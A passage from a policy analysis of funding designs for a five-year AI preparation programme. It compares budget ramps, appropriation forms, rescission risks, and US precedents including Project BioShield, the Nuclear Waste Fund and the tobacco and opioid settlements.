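| 3 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.4 | 780 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.4 | 240 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.4 | 240 |
| Total | 10.0 | 2,350 | 10.0 | 2,710 |

Both versions pay for 10,000 researcher-years. With the flat budget, students who start training during the first year's hiring rush would find about an eighth as many openings a year later, even though the budget had not been cut. The ramp spreads most of the hiring over three years, which gives universities and employers time to train people.

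The ramp also reduces disruption at the start. Building five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one, and economists often assume that the cost rises with the square of the change. On that assumption, the flat budget's jump from nothing to $2 billion scores 4 (2²), while the ramp's steps of $1 billion, $0.8 billion and $0.6 billion score 2 in total (1² + 0.8² + 0.6²).

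If the programme ended suddenly, the ramp would lose nearly all of this advantage. Dropping from $2 billion to nothing would add 4 to the flat budget's score, for a total of 8, and dropping from $2.4 billion would add 5.8 to the ramp's, for a total of 7.8. A steeper ramp that climbed evenly from $0.5 billion to $3.5 billion would also total $10 billion, but with the same sudden end it would score much worse, at 14.8.

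The ramp is therefore better if the pause is likely to last, most of the work depends on hiring, and there is a plan for the sixth year. Issues in Science and Technology suggests one such plan, in which funders add a little to each grant and universities have to save it to support researchers when budgets level off. Saving 5 per cent of the reference programme would provide $500 million, enough to fund a quarter of a normal year.

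A flat budget is better for a short pause because it provides $4 billion in the first two years, compared with $2.8 billion under the ramp. It would also lose less to later cuts. If a later legislature halved funding for the last two years, the flat budget would lose $2 billion and the ramp $2.4 billion, so a ramp needs stronger legal protection for its later years.

Spending can rise faster on some budget lines than on others. A government can rent chips and start repairing vulnerable software almost immediately, while building up the research staff over several years. If unspent money carries over to the next year, managers have less reason to fund poor projects just to use up the budget.

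### If money is not the scarce input

Some people doubt that more money would help much, because talent, access to frontier models and time are harder to get. CAISI's problems support this view, and a budget of $28 million would not fix any of them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Transformer credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but notes that no company or agency has to act on its findings. According to ABC News, CAISI's director was hired and fired within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

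The British institute, AISI, has no regulatory powers either, yet Transformer found that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none from CAISI. AISI has far more money than CAISI and more than three times the staff. The comparison suggests that funding matters, though AISI's close ties to the rest of the British government may also have helped.

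The objection applies unevenly to the reference programme, because a shortage of talent mainly affects researchers and regulators, who account for $950 million a year, nearly half the budget. Higher pay and the temporary "tours of duty" that Kratsios wants for outside experts would help, but if the number of qualified people is fixed in the short run, higher pay mostly moves them between employers. The case for increasing funding gradually is therefore strongest for these budget lines.

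Lack of access mainly affects the testing facilities and the researchers who use them. Testers who can study only public versions of a model may miss what an unreleased one can do. Money alone can't solve this if companies refuse access, but a legal right to it would cost little. Britain's biosecurity laboratory will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, more than the £165 million of public money for the whole biosecurity initiative. Credits pay for using a model but don't include permission to examine how it works, and they leave the laboratory dependent on companies whose products it may need to criticise.

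Time matters most for biological defences, since medical countermeasures need laboratory work and trials that extra money can shorten only so far. Funding for this work should start early, even if spending is slow at first. Computing power and much of the cyber work are easier to buy quickly. A reserved share of developers' chips could also replace some of the $525 million for computing.

The objection supports changing the order of spending more than it supports a smaller total. Access rights and government pay rules should come before the large staff budget, because a testing body that can't hire experts or see the models could not make much use of $800 million.

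## Choosing the form of the public money

Once a legislature has agreed to spend $10 billion over five years, it must choose the legal form of the money. The form determines who can take the money back, when, and how many votes that requires. Any five-year period in the United States includes at least two congressional elections and one presidential election, so the programme may come to depend on funding from politicians who did not create it.

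### Five forms of appropriation

The forms differ mainly in how long an agency has to commit the money. Money not committed by the deadline expires, but the agency can still pay bills from commitments it made in time. American appropriations last one fiscal year, ending on September 30, unless the law expressly provides otherwise (Aherne 2024, *Appropriations Duration of Availability*).

Under annual appropriations, Congress would have to approve $2 billion for the reference programme every year. Each renewal would need a majority in the House, the president's signature and, in practice, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. *The Appropriations Process*, a congressional guide, notes that spending bills have no special privilege in the Senate, so a minority can block them like most other bills.

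Congress usually passes its regular spending bills late. In the meantime it relies on continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that keep agencies running, generally at about the previous year's rate. *Continuing Resolutions* (Murray, 2020) counts at least one in 41 of the 44 fiscal years from 1977 to 2020. These laws have typically barred agencies from starting new activities, so a new preparation programme might have to wait months for funding. They would also slow a programme's planned growth. If the budget was due to rise from $1 billion to $1.8 billion in the second year, a four-month stopgap at the old rate would delay about $267 million. The current year is typical. By late November 2026, nearly two months into the fiscal year, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (Akin, 2026).

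Multi-year appropriations give an agency two or more years to commit the money. Despite the name, they don't promise any new money for the following year, and many accounts receive a new multi-year sum every year. No-year appropriations last until the agency has spent them, and Congress could use one to provide the whole $10 billion at the start.

A drafter who wants either of these faces two obstacles. House and Senate rules require an existing law to authorise the longer period, so the law that creates the pause should include that permission. Budget scorekeepers also generally count the full sum in the year it first becomes available, so a $10 billion no-year appropriation would compete with everything else in that year's budget.

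Advance appropriations avoid the second obstacle. Congress passes them now, but the money becomes available in a later fiscal year and counts against that year's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding* gives the examples of veterans' hospitals, funded one year ahead, and public broadcasting, funded two years ahead. These programmes can keep running when the yearly bills are late. But Congress limits the total it provides this way, so it would probably have to make an exception for four future payments of $2 billion.

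Mandatory spending continues under a standing law. To reduce it, Congress has to amend that law, either by an ordinary bill or through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

| Form | How long an agency can commit the money | How Congress can cut it | Can the executive let it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Until September 30 | Provide less the next year, or nothing | Yes, every September |
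| Multi-year | Until September 30 of a later year | Cancel whatever is uncommitted | Yes, in the last September |
| No-year | Until it is all spent | Cancel whatever is uncommitted | No, but it can delay |
| Advance | From the start of a later fiscal year | Cancel it before or after that date | Only if the money has an expiry date |
| Mandatory | As the standing law provides | Amend the law; automatic cuts may also apply | Only if the money has an expiry date |

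Britain relies more on political promises. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years in a spending review, but Parliament still approves the money annually. The AI Security Institute's £240 million comes from such a review. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can keep its promise more easily than an American administration can, because it has no filibuster to overcome. But the multi-year plan is a government decision and not a law, so the promise is also easier to break. Ministers reopened the plan in October 2026 to give AI security more money, and a later chancellor could reopen it to give less.

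### Cancelling money that Congress has already provided

A rescission is a law that cancels money before an agency has committed it. Congress can put one in any spending bill. For example, Congress provided $4 billion in advance for rental assistance in fiscal 2012 and then rescinded $650 million of it in that year's spending law.

Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president can also ask Congress to rescind funding. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) describes the procedure. The president sends Congress a list of cuts and may freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session. If Congress passes a bill approving the cuts, they become permanent; otherwise spending must resume. Senators cannot filibuster the bill. In 2025 Congress approved roughly $9 billion of cuts this way.

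A simple majority could thus cancel preparation money that needed 60 Senate votes to pass, provided the president wants it cancelled. This is a serious problem for any large sum paid up front, and a longer spending period makes it worse by leaving money uncommitted for longer.

### The 2025 and 2026 impoundment disputes

Impoundment is a refusal by the executive to spend money that Congress has provided. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 because President Nixon did this repeatedly, but the act has a gap. Normally, if the president asks Congress to cancel funding and Congress does nothing, the money survives. But if the president sends the request just before the fiscal year ends, the money expires while Congress still has time left to consider it. *What is a “Pocket Rescission” and is It Legal?*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, calls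 this a pocket rescission.

In 2025 President Trump used the manoeuvre on $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first time in nearly 50 years that a president had tried it. The Supreme Court declined to stop him. It found that the plaintiffs probably had no right to sue and did not decide whether the manoeuvre was legal, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, an Associated Press article carried by Boston 25 News, reports that the president's authority over foreign affairs was also a major factor in the decision.

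On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump did it again with about $810 million, this time mostly domestic. The House was out of session until November. NEPM's *What to know about the $810 million in spending canceled* (2026) reports that services for refugees and other non-citizens lost $567 million and that some research grants were also cut. Four days later, GAO concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that a president may not hold money past its expiry date unless Congress has rescinded it. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, rejects that reading and accuses GAO of partisanship. By October 2 the administration faced several lawsuits, including some from states, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026).

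The foreign-affairs argument would not help a president cancel money for a domestic testing agency, though it might apply to research on verifying a treaty. Winning in court could still take years. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, observes that courts often cannot review this area of law at all. A drafter could try to improve the odds by giving grant recipients an explicit right to sue.

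Some members of Congress want to close the gap. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators tried to ban requests within 90 days of an expiry date, but Senator Ron Johnson blocked them. Akin expects Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, to insist on restrictions. The designer of a preparation programme can avoid the problem without waiting for those restrictions by using no-year money, which has no expiry date. The executive could still delay spending it, and during a pause of fixed length a year's delay may do as much damage as a cut.

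Committing money early also helps, since a pocket rescission can only affect money still uncommitted in September. But agencies do not fully control how quickly they commit money. Susan Collins, the senior Republican on Senate appropriations, says the White House budget office deliberately held back the 2026 money for months.

### Project BioShield

Project BioShield is probably the closest American precedent for committing money years ahead to defences against a rare catastrophe. A 2004 law let the health department promise to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons up to ten years before delivery. Companies had seen little reason to develop products that might never have a customer, and the promise guaranteed them a buyer.

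Congress provided $5.593 billion in advance for fiscal years 2004 to 2013. The health department could commit no more than $890 million in the first year and $3.418 billion over the first five. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* lists what Congress later took out:

| Fiscal year | 2004 | 2005 | 2006–08 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
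| Rescinded or transferred ($ million) | 5 | 20 | 0 | 412 | 609 | 415 | 415 | 415 | 2,291 |

Congress removed 41 per cent of the fund, making nearly all of the cuts in the second half of the decade. By then the largest early contract had failed. The department had agreed to pay VaxGen $879 million for a new anthrax vaccine, but cancelled the deal in 2006 when the company missed a milestone.

Most of the $2.291 billion removed from the fund still went to preparedness. About $1.8 billion paid for developing the same kinds of medical products to the point where the government could buy them, and another $304 million paid for basic research on biodefence and infectious disease. Only $162 million went to pandemic influenza or was rescinded. Congress seems to have decided that a fund limited to purchases was too narrow when so few products were ready to buy. That was arguably good oversight, but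 it also shows how easily a later Congress can move protected money.

The programme received less money after the return to yearly votes. For fiscal 2014 Congress provided $255 million, less than half of the $560 million a year it had authorised. The old fund had committed about $330 million a year on average, even after all the transfers.

### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

The Prevention and Public Health Fund's permanent appropriation was supposed to grow to $2 billion a year, by coincidence the size of the reference programme. The Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) compares the original plan with the money that health agencies received:

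| Fiscal year | Planned in 2010 ($ million) | Received ($ million) | Lost to sequestration ($ million) | Share of plan received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| 2011 | 750 | 750 | 0 | 100% |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 949 | 51 | 76% |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 928 | 72 | 62% |
| 2015 | 2,000 | 927 | 73 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2,000 | 932 | 68 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 931 | 69 | 47% |
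| 2018 | 2,000 | 841 | 59 | 42% |
| 2019 | 2,000 | 844 | 55 | 42% |
| 2020 | 2,000 | 894 | 56 | 45% |
| 2021 | 2,000 | 896 | 54 | 45% |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 943 | 57 | 47% |
| 2023 | 2,000 | 943 | 57 | 47% |
| Total | 23,000 | 12,278 | 671 | 53% |

Sequestration, the automatic percentage cut that applies to some mandatory programmes, explains only about 6 per cent of the shortfall. Congress caused the rest by amending the fund's schedule, starting two years after it created the fund. In most of these laws, the cut helped pay for something else. In 2016, for example, Congress took $3.5 billion from the fund's next seven years to help pay for the 21st Century Cures Act, a medical research law, according to the American Public Health Association (APHA).

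Permanent funding has a weakness that yearly funding lacks. When a law promises $2 billion a year indefinitely, legislators can cut many future years of funding at once and use the savings, and the people who would have received the money in 2022 have no part in the decision in 2016. The protection still had some value, since the fund had 47 per cent of its planned budget in its fourteenth year, while many grant programmes without such protection have ended altogether.

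The health secretary also stretched the fund's purpose in fiscal 2013 by spending $454 million, almost half of what was available, on enrolling people in health insurance. The department argued that insured people get more preventive care, but both supporters and opponents of the fund objected. Since 2014 Congress has decided each year which programmes receive the money, so the fund is again partly subject to the yearly process it was designed to avoid.

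### The Cures Act account

The same Cures Act that took money from the prevention fund created the best-protected of the three accounts. It set out ten years of funding for particular projects at NIH, including research on cancer and the brain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026), Congress provided every dollar on the schedule:

| Fiscal year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
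|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled and provided ($ million) | 352 | 496 | 711 | 492 | 404 | 496 | 1,085 | 407 | 127 | 226 | 4,796 |

Congress had to vote for the account's money each year because it is not mandatory spending. But amounts up to the scheduled figure do not count towards the legal limits on yearly spending. Cutting the account would free no room under those limits for anything else, so legislators were probably much less tempted to cut it. The money also stays available until NIH spends it, and NIH can move it to other accounts only for the purposes named in the act.

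The good record may have other explanations. Medical research is popular with both parties, and the account was never more than about 2 per cent of NIH's budget. An AI preparation programme would be much larger than the bodies it supports now, and no patients' groups would lobby for it. The exemption also has no effect when Congress has no binding spending limits.

The schedule also had a drawback, because fixing the amounts in advance locks in the low years along with the high ones. The account's drop from $1,085 million to $407 million in 2024 was the main reason that NIH's total budget fell for the first time since 2013, according to the 2024 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. In 2025 a stopgap law would have kept the account at $407 million, but Congress added a clause to bring it down to the scheduled $127 million.

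None of these arrangements protects against inflation. NIH's budget rose from $27.2 billion in 2003 to $47.5 billion in 2026, but the prices of biomedical research rose faster, so the 2026 budget buys 10.3 per cent less research. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the reference programme's $10 billion is worth $9.43 billion in first-year dollars. AI researchers' pay could easily rise faster than that, so the law should link the yearly amounts to a suitable index of wages or research costs.

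### The reference programme under each form

Suppose Congress votes on the reference programme every year and cuts it by 10 per cent in each of years three, four and five. The payments are $2 billion, $2 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.62 billion and $1.458 billion, for a total of $8.88 billion. No single cut looks large, but the budget in year five is 27 per cent below the plan.

Legislators cannot cut a programme funded by an up-front no-year sum simply by failing to renew it, but they can rescind money it has not yet committed. If the programme commits $2 billion a year, it still has $6 billion uncommitted at the end of year two. If Congress rescinded half of this, the programme would receive $7 billion in total, much less than under the yearly votes. The up-front sum provides more money than the yearly votes only if a rescission at that point takes less than about 19 per cent of the uncommitted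 balance.

The table applies the losses from the three American cases as well. All figures are before inflation.

| Form | Assumed loss | Received over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual | 10% cut in each of years three, four and five | 8.88 |
| No-year, paid up front | None | 10.00 |
| No-year, paid up front | Half of the uncommitted balance after year two | 7.00 |
| Advance | BioShield's loss in its first five years, as a share of the money for those years | 9.93 |
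| Advance | BioShield's loss over ten years, counting all transfers | 5.90 |
| Mandatory | Sequestration at the prevention fund's 2023 rate of 5.7% | 9.43 |
| Mandatory | The prevention fund's shortfall in its first five years | 8.25 |
| Yearly votes outside the spending limits | The Cures Act account's record | 10.00 |

Three cases are too few to give reliable odds, and all of them concern health, but they suggest that how long the money must last matters more than its label. BioShield and the prevention fund both did well for a few years and badly afterwards, so funding for a three-year pause needs less protection than funding for a ten-year one.

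Advance payments are less tempting to cancel than a lump sum, an advantage the table doesn't show. Each payment counts in the year it becomes available, so cancelling year-five money in year two should free no room in year two's budget, while cancelling a large no-year balance produces savings immediately. Of the two, five dated payments are the safer design, preferably with no expiry date once they arrive, so that a president can't withhold the money until it lapses.

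### The case against protection

Yearly votes make officials explain how they spent the money. An AI testing agency with five years of funding already secured can ignore awkward questions for longer, and the health secretary's use of the prevention fund in 2013 shows the risk of wide discretion. Critics of advance appropriations also point out that agencies often cannot forecast their needs. This worry is stronger for AI than for hospitals, since a programme designed around the chatbots of 2023 would have been poorly suited to the agent swarms of 2026.

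Large unspent balances create a different problem, because they make a programme look overfunded even when it is being careful. NIH's experience suggests that research money should build up gradually, but a preparation programme that did this with a lump sum would have the most money sitting idle in its early years. Its managers would then have a choice between hiring too quickly and inviting a raid. (Trust funds fed by fees or legal settlements face the same difficulty.)

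Staged release partly addresses this. The law can provide all five payments but release them one year at a time, as the early BioShield limits did more loosely. Release has to be automatic unless Congress votes to stop it, because requiring a fresh approval for each payment would bring back yearly votes.

A scheduled review can correct outdated plans. After two years, outside reviewers might recommend moving money from a failed testing method to cyber defence, for example. The law should allow such transfers only between kinds of preparation work. BioShield's managers could only buy products, so Congress had to intervene each time the money was more useful for development. A broader purpose, with a published explanation for every transfer, would have handled this more openly, and Congress could still have questioned the managers at yearly hearings without putting the whole budget at risk.

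Managers can also shrink the exposed balance by signing long contracts. If the programme had its $10 billion up front and committed all five years of its computing budget at the start, about $2.6 billion would be safe from rescission. The uncommitted balance after year two would be $4.4 billion instead of $6 billion, and a rescission of half would take $2.2 billion instead of $3 billion. But the programme would be tied for five years to chips that may be obsolete after three, so the contract should let the agency exchange old chips for newer ones, even at a somewhat higher price.

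## Earmarked money left unspent or diverted: the Nuclear Waste Fund and the tobacco settlement

A legislature can also fund preparation from a dedicated source, such as a yearly levy on AI developers or yearly payments from them to settle a lawsuit. The advantage over an appropriation is that the money keeps arriving even after public interest fades. But two large American schemes of this kind have mostly failed to pay for what their supporters wanted. Nuclear power companies have paid the federal government $21.8 billion since 1983 to dispose of their waste, and most of the money remains unspent. Tobacco companies have paid the states every year since a settlement in 1998, and the states have spent most of that money on purposes other than reducing smoking.

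### The nuclear waste fee

Spent reactor fuel is hot and highly radioactive, and it has to stay isolated from the environment for up to a million years. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Department of Energy responsible for burying it and required the power companies to cover the cost. From 1983 the companies paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, or about $7.9 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity would have contributed $10 if its supplier passed on the whole fee. In return for the fees, the department signed contracts promising to start taking the fuel by January 31, 1998.

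The arrangement had several features that a drafter of an AI levy might want to copy. The companies that created the waste paid for its disposal, the government had a contractual deadline, and the department had to review the fee periodically to make sure it would cover the cost. The fee raised about $750 million a year, according to Congressional Budget Office testimony to a House subcommittee (Cawley, 2015, *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*). The Treasury credited the fees to a separate account, the Nuclear Waste Fund, and invested the unspent balance in government securities.

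### How the budget rules discouraged spending

The 1982 act let the department collect the fees, but the department needed a yearly appropriation to spend them, as Bearden (2015) told the same subcommittee in *Nuclear Waste Fund*. Budget officials count the fees as a reduction in mandatory spending, so the deficit falls in the year the money arrives. But they count money that Congress appropriates from the fund as ordinary yearly spending, which is subject to the limits Congress sets.

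Suppose the companies pay $750 million in fees in a year and Congress appropriates $300 million for the repository. The fees reduce the deficit but create no room under the spending limit, so the appropriations committees must give other programmes $300 million less. If they provide nothing for the repository, they can spend that $300 million elsewhere, and the fees still reduce the deficit by the full $750 million. Legislators therefore have a reason to keep the fee and neglect the repository.

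Saving the fees for later does not make them easier to spend either. The government used them to borrow less in the years it received them, so using them again to offset later spending would count them twice. This accounting is reasonable, and the Treasury still owes the money to the fund. But a later Congress that wants to spend the balance has to find room for it in the budget as if nobody had ever paid the fee. By the end of fiscal 2015, the companies had paid $21.6 billion and the government had spent $7.6 billion from the fund. The remaining $14 billion had reduced federal deficits.

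By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, sets its fees by a formula based on the amount Congress provides. The appropriation triggers the fees, so they offset it, and the commission's budget takes up much less room under the limit. Officials knew about the waste fund's problem well before the repository lost its money. The Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2007) describes a Bush administration proposal to change how the budget counted the fund's fees so that Congress could increase funding more easily. Congress had not passed a similar bill the year before.

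The Nuclear Waste Fund is a fairly typical American earmarked account. Bearden lists others with the same restrictions, including those for maintaining harbours and cleaning up toxic sites. An AI levy modelled on an existing trust fund could easily have the same problem.

The 1982 act exempts waste fund money from apportionment, according to OpenOMB's *Nuclear Waste Disposal*. Apportionment is the step in which the White House budget office normally releases an agency's appropriation in instalments, which gives it a chance to slow spending. An AI preparation law could use the same exemption to prevent the kind of delay that Senator Collins complained about in 2026, but the exemption would help little if Congress appropriated almost nothing.

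### The end of Yucca Mountain

In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for the repository. Nevada objected, and the Obama administration cited the state's opposition when it halted the project. Congress has appropriated no new money for the project since fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Nevada had little financial reason to want it finished. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists payments into the fund by state, and Nevada is not on the list. Illinois tops it with nearly $2.3 billion.

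Two court cases followed, with different results. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to continue its licensing review with the money it had left, about $13.5 million. The commission's staff completed their safety evaluation and concluded that the repository would meet the applicable standards, but they advised against authorising construction until the government had secured land and water rights and completed an environmental study. By the time the commission finished that study in 2016, it had spent nearly all the money. In June 2025 the commission spent $376 on the review and had $208,718 left (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2025).

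In the second case, filed in 2011, state utility regulators and the nuclear industry challenged the fee itself, objecting to paying for a disposal programme that no longer existed (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026). In November 2013 the court ordered the department to reduce the fee to zero, because the department could not justify collecting it without an identifiable plan for the waste. The department stopped collecting it in May 2014. This was fair to electricity customers, but it ended the fund's main income without moving any waste. The department can bring the fee back if it shows that it needs the money for a credible plan. It cannot wait forever, though, because operators stop paying when their reactors close.

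The Nuclear Waste Fund is the more useful case for AI preparation. A court could make a reluctant agency finish an important piece of work while money was available, but it could not make Congress provide more. If the department and the commission had been able to draw on the fund without a vote, the same order might have taken the review to a decision. Nevada would still have objected, and a licence would not have guaranteed a repository. But opponents would have had to win an argument about the site or change the law, whereas in fact they only needed Congress to stop funding the work.

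Later governments have not revived the project. The first Trump administration requested money to restart licensing in fiscal 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Congress refused each time. In January 2026 the department invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses" that could include storage and disposal sites. Twenty-six states applied, and in July the department named Idaho, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Utah as finalists. It has asked for plans that rely mainly on private and state capital, even though the federal government has a large fund for this purpose. Yucca Mountain remains the only site the law authorises for permanent disposal.

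The fund held $51.4 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. It earned $1.9 billion that year, nearly all of it interest, which is almost enough to pay for the reference programme. Congress appropriated $12.04 million from the fund for 2026, a little more than two days' interest, and the Department requests the same amount for 2027 in its *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

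### What taxpayers owe for the delay

The 1998 deadline passed without a repository, so the power companies have had to keep storing the fuel. About 99,000 metric tons had accumulated by May 2026, nearly all of it at the plants that produced it. The companies have sued for the cost of storing it and have mostly won. Cawley's testimony and the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) give figures ten years apart:

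| $ billion | End of fiscal 2015 | End of fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of the Nuclear Waste Fund | 34.3 | 51.4 |
| Damages paid so far | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Damages paid in that year | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Estimated damages still to come | 23.7 | 38.6–44.3 |

The government has now paid more in damages than the $11.5 billion it has spent on the whole disposal programme since 1983, although neither total is adjusted for inflation. The estimate of future damages is uncertain because it depends on how long reactors keep running and assumes that Congress will fund interim storage and change the law to allow it. It could well be too low, since the 2015 estimate assumed the department would start taking waste within ten years.

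The damages for failing to build a repository come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for legal claims against the United States, not from the waste fund or the department's budget. The government can pay this $1.1 billion a year without a vote, while building a repository would require new appropriations every year. Legislators can therefore put off the work without the damages appearing in any budget they vote on.

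The contractual penalty for failing to take spent nuclear fuel has not made the government keep its promise, probably because nobody who could fix the problem bears the cost. A similar penalty might also fail to hold a government to its promises about AI preparation. The penalty has also given the government a reason to promise less. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says*, the policy analysts Bowen and Ponangi believe that amendments to the standard contract have weakened the Department of Energy's obligation to take the fuel.

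### The tobacco settlement

The money collected for the Nuclear Waste Fund has stayed in the fund, and little of the work it was meant to pay for has been done. States, by contrast, have spent their tobacco settlement payments on almost everything, because they can use the money freely.

In November 1998 the largest American cigarette manufacturers settled with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating smoking-related illness. The other four states had already settled separately. The manufacturers agreed to accept marketing restrictions and make annual payments, then estimated to total $206 billion over the first 25 years. The payments continue for as long as the manufacturers sell cigarettes in the United States, and the amount depends on how many they sell.

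Many public-health campaigners expected the states to use much of this money to prevent smoking and help smokers quit. But the settlement did not require this, and most state legislatures treated the payments as ordinary revenue. According to *Broken Promises to Our Children*, a report by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups, the states will spend $728.6 million on prevention and quitting programmes in fiscal 2026, or 22 per cent of the $3.3 billion that the CDC recommends. Maine is the only state that meets its recommended level, and 17 states spend less than a tenth of theirs.

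The same groups calculate that the states spend 3.4 per cent of their tobacco revenue on these programmes. But two-thirds of that $21.7 billion in revenue comes from tobacco taxes, and the settlement brings in about $7 billion, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue*. The states' spending equals about 10 per cent of the settlement payments, and less than half of those payments would cover the CDC's recommendation in full.

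Spending has also been unstable. *Total State Tobacco Prevention Spending*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, shows that it reached $749.7 million in 2002, fell to $542.8 million by 2004, recovered to $717.2 million in 2008 and then fell to $456.7 million in 2012. Both declines followed recessions, when states were short of money. GAO's audit of fiscal years 2000 to 2005 found that the states had allocated about 23 per cent of the settlement proceeds to budget shortfalls and only 3.5 per cent to tobacco control. Over the 28 years of records, which begin in 1999, the states have spent about $17.2 billion on prevention, roughly five years' worth at the level the CDC now recommends.

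The settlement probably did some good for tobacco control. Only three states had spent any of their own money on prevention before 1999, and a statistical study by the economist Monica Singhal suggests that the settlement raised such spending. Smoking has also fallen a great deal, to nearly 10 per cent of adults, partly because of higher cigarette prices. A legislator could argue that states had already paid to treat sick smokers and were entitled to spend the compensation however they liked. This is legally right, so the campaigners can publish a critical report every year but can't sue a state for breaking the settlement.

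Kentucky gives half of its tobacco settlement money to agricultural diversification and divides the rest between early childhood and health care, with nothing specifically for tobacco prevention, according to The Lexington Times' *Kentucky receives $94.4M tobacco settlement, but prevention funding lags*. Helping farmers replace tobacco with other crops has some connection to the original problem. Legislators could use a similar connection to justify spending an AI preparation fund on broadband or computer lessons.

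Two parts of the settlement money had better protection. The settlement paid for a new foundation, now called Truth Initiative, to run campaigns against youth smoking. State legislatures never received these payments, so they could not divert them. Most of the payments stopped after 2003, however, when the manufacturers' market share fell below a level set in the agreement. In Oklahoma, voters amended the state constitution in 2000 to put a rising proportion of the state's payments, eventually three-quarters, into an endowment. Its trustees can spend only the investment earnings, and only on health and a few related purposes.

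### Selling future payments for cash

Many states sold bonds through special public corporations, which used future tobacco settlement payments to repay investors. Each received a large sum immediately and gave up some or all of its payments for decades. GAO found that about $16 billion of the $52.6 billion states received between fiscal 2000 and 2005 came from such sales.

The one respectable reason for states to sell bonds backed by their tobacco settlement payments was to pass investors some of the risk that cigarette sales would fall faster than expected. But the bonds also let governors and legislators close a budget gap during their own term with money that would otherwise have gone to their successors. Some of the bonds require no payments for many years while interest accumulates, so the eventual debt is far larger than the cash the state received.

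The same operation would badly damage the reference programme. Suppose a levy will bring in $2 billion at the end of each of its five years, and the government sells the last three payments at the start of the first year. If investors want a return of 6 per cent a year, they will pay about $4.8 billion for the $6 billion. If the government spends that cash on something else, preparation has no income after the second year, even though the companies still pay the levy in full. A future legislature would have to restore the money from another source, because the investors would have a legal claim to the levy.

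Selling future income can be useful. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation sells bonds backed by governments' long-term aid pledges and spends the proceeds on vaccines. During a short pause, an AI fund might reasonably borrow against its future income to pay for laboratories early. The law would have to restrict the proceeds to preparation and ensure that enough income remained to run the laboratories afterwards.

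### What the opioid settlements changed

Lawyers for the states and local governments that sued companies over the opioid epidemic knew what had happened to the tobacco money. The national settlements with three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson, which took effect in 2022, are worth up to $26 billion over 18 years. They require governments to spend at least 85 per cent of the money on opioid remediation, such as treating addiction and preventing overdoses, and they list approved uses. Later settlements with other companies have brought the total above $50 billion.

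This is much stricter than the tobacco settlement, but the reporting rules are weak. The main agreements require governments to report only spending on purposes other than remediation, so a town that classifies all its spending as remediation need not tell the public what it bought. The agreements also don't prohibit supplanting, so a county can use settlement money for an addiction clinic it already funded and spend the savings on roads. Some states have added their own bans on supplanting or stricter reporting rules.

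KFF Health News and its research partners tried to trace the more than $6 billion that governments received in 2022 and 2023. They found that governments had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third for later. They could not trace the rest, because many places published no account of it. Governments may have had good reason to save some of the money, since payments will continue for years and treatment services take time to build. The untraceable third is more worrying, because nobody can enforce an 85 per cent rule without knowing how governments spent the money.

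Disputes over purpose can arise even under the stricter rules. In 2025 New Jersey's legislature directed $45 million of opioid settlement money to hospital systems that faced federal funding cuts, over the objection of the state's attorney general. The list of approved uses is so broad that this spending may qualify, since hospitals treat people with addictions. AI preparation would be at least as hard to define, because better computing systems and more capable models can help safety researchers as well as everyone else.

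### What the 2020 conservation law changed

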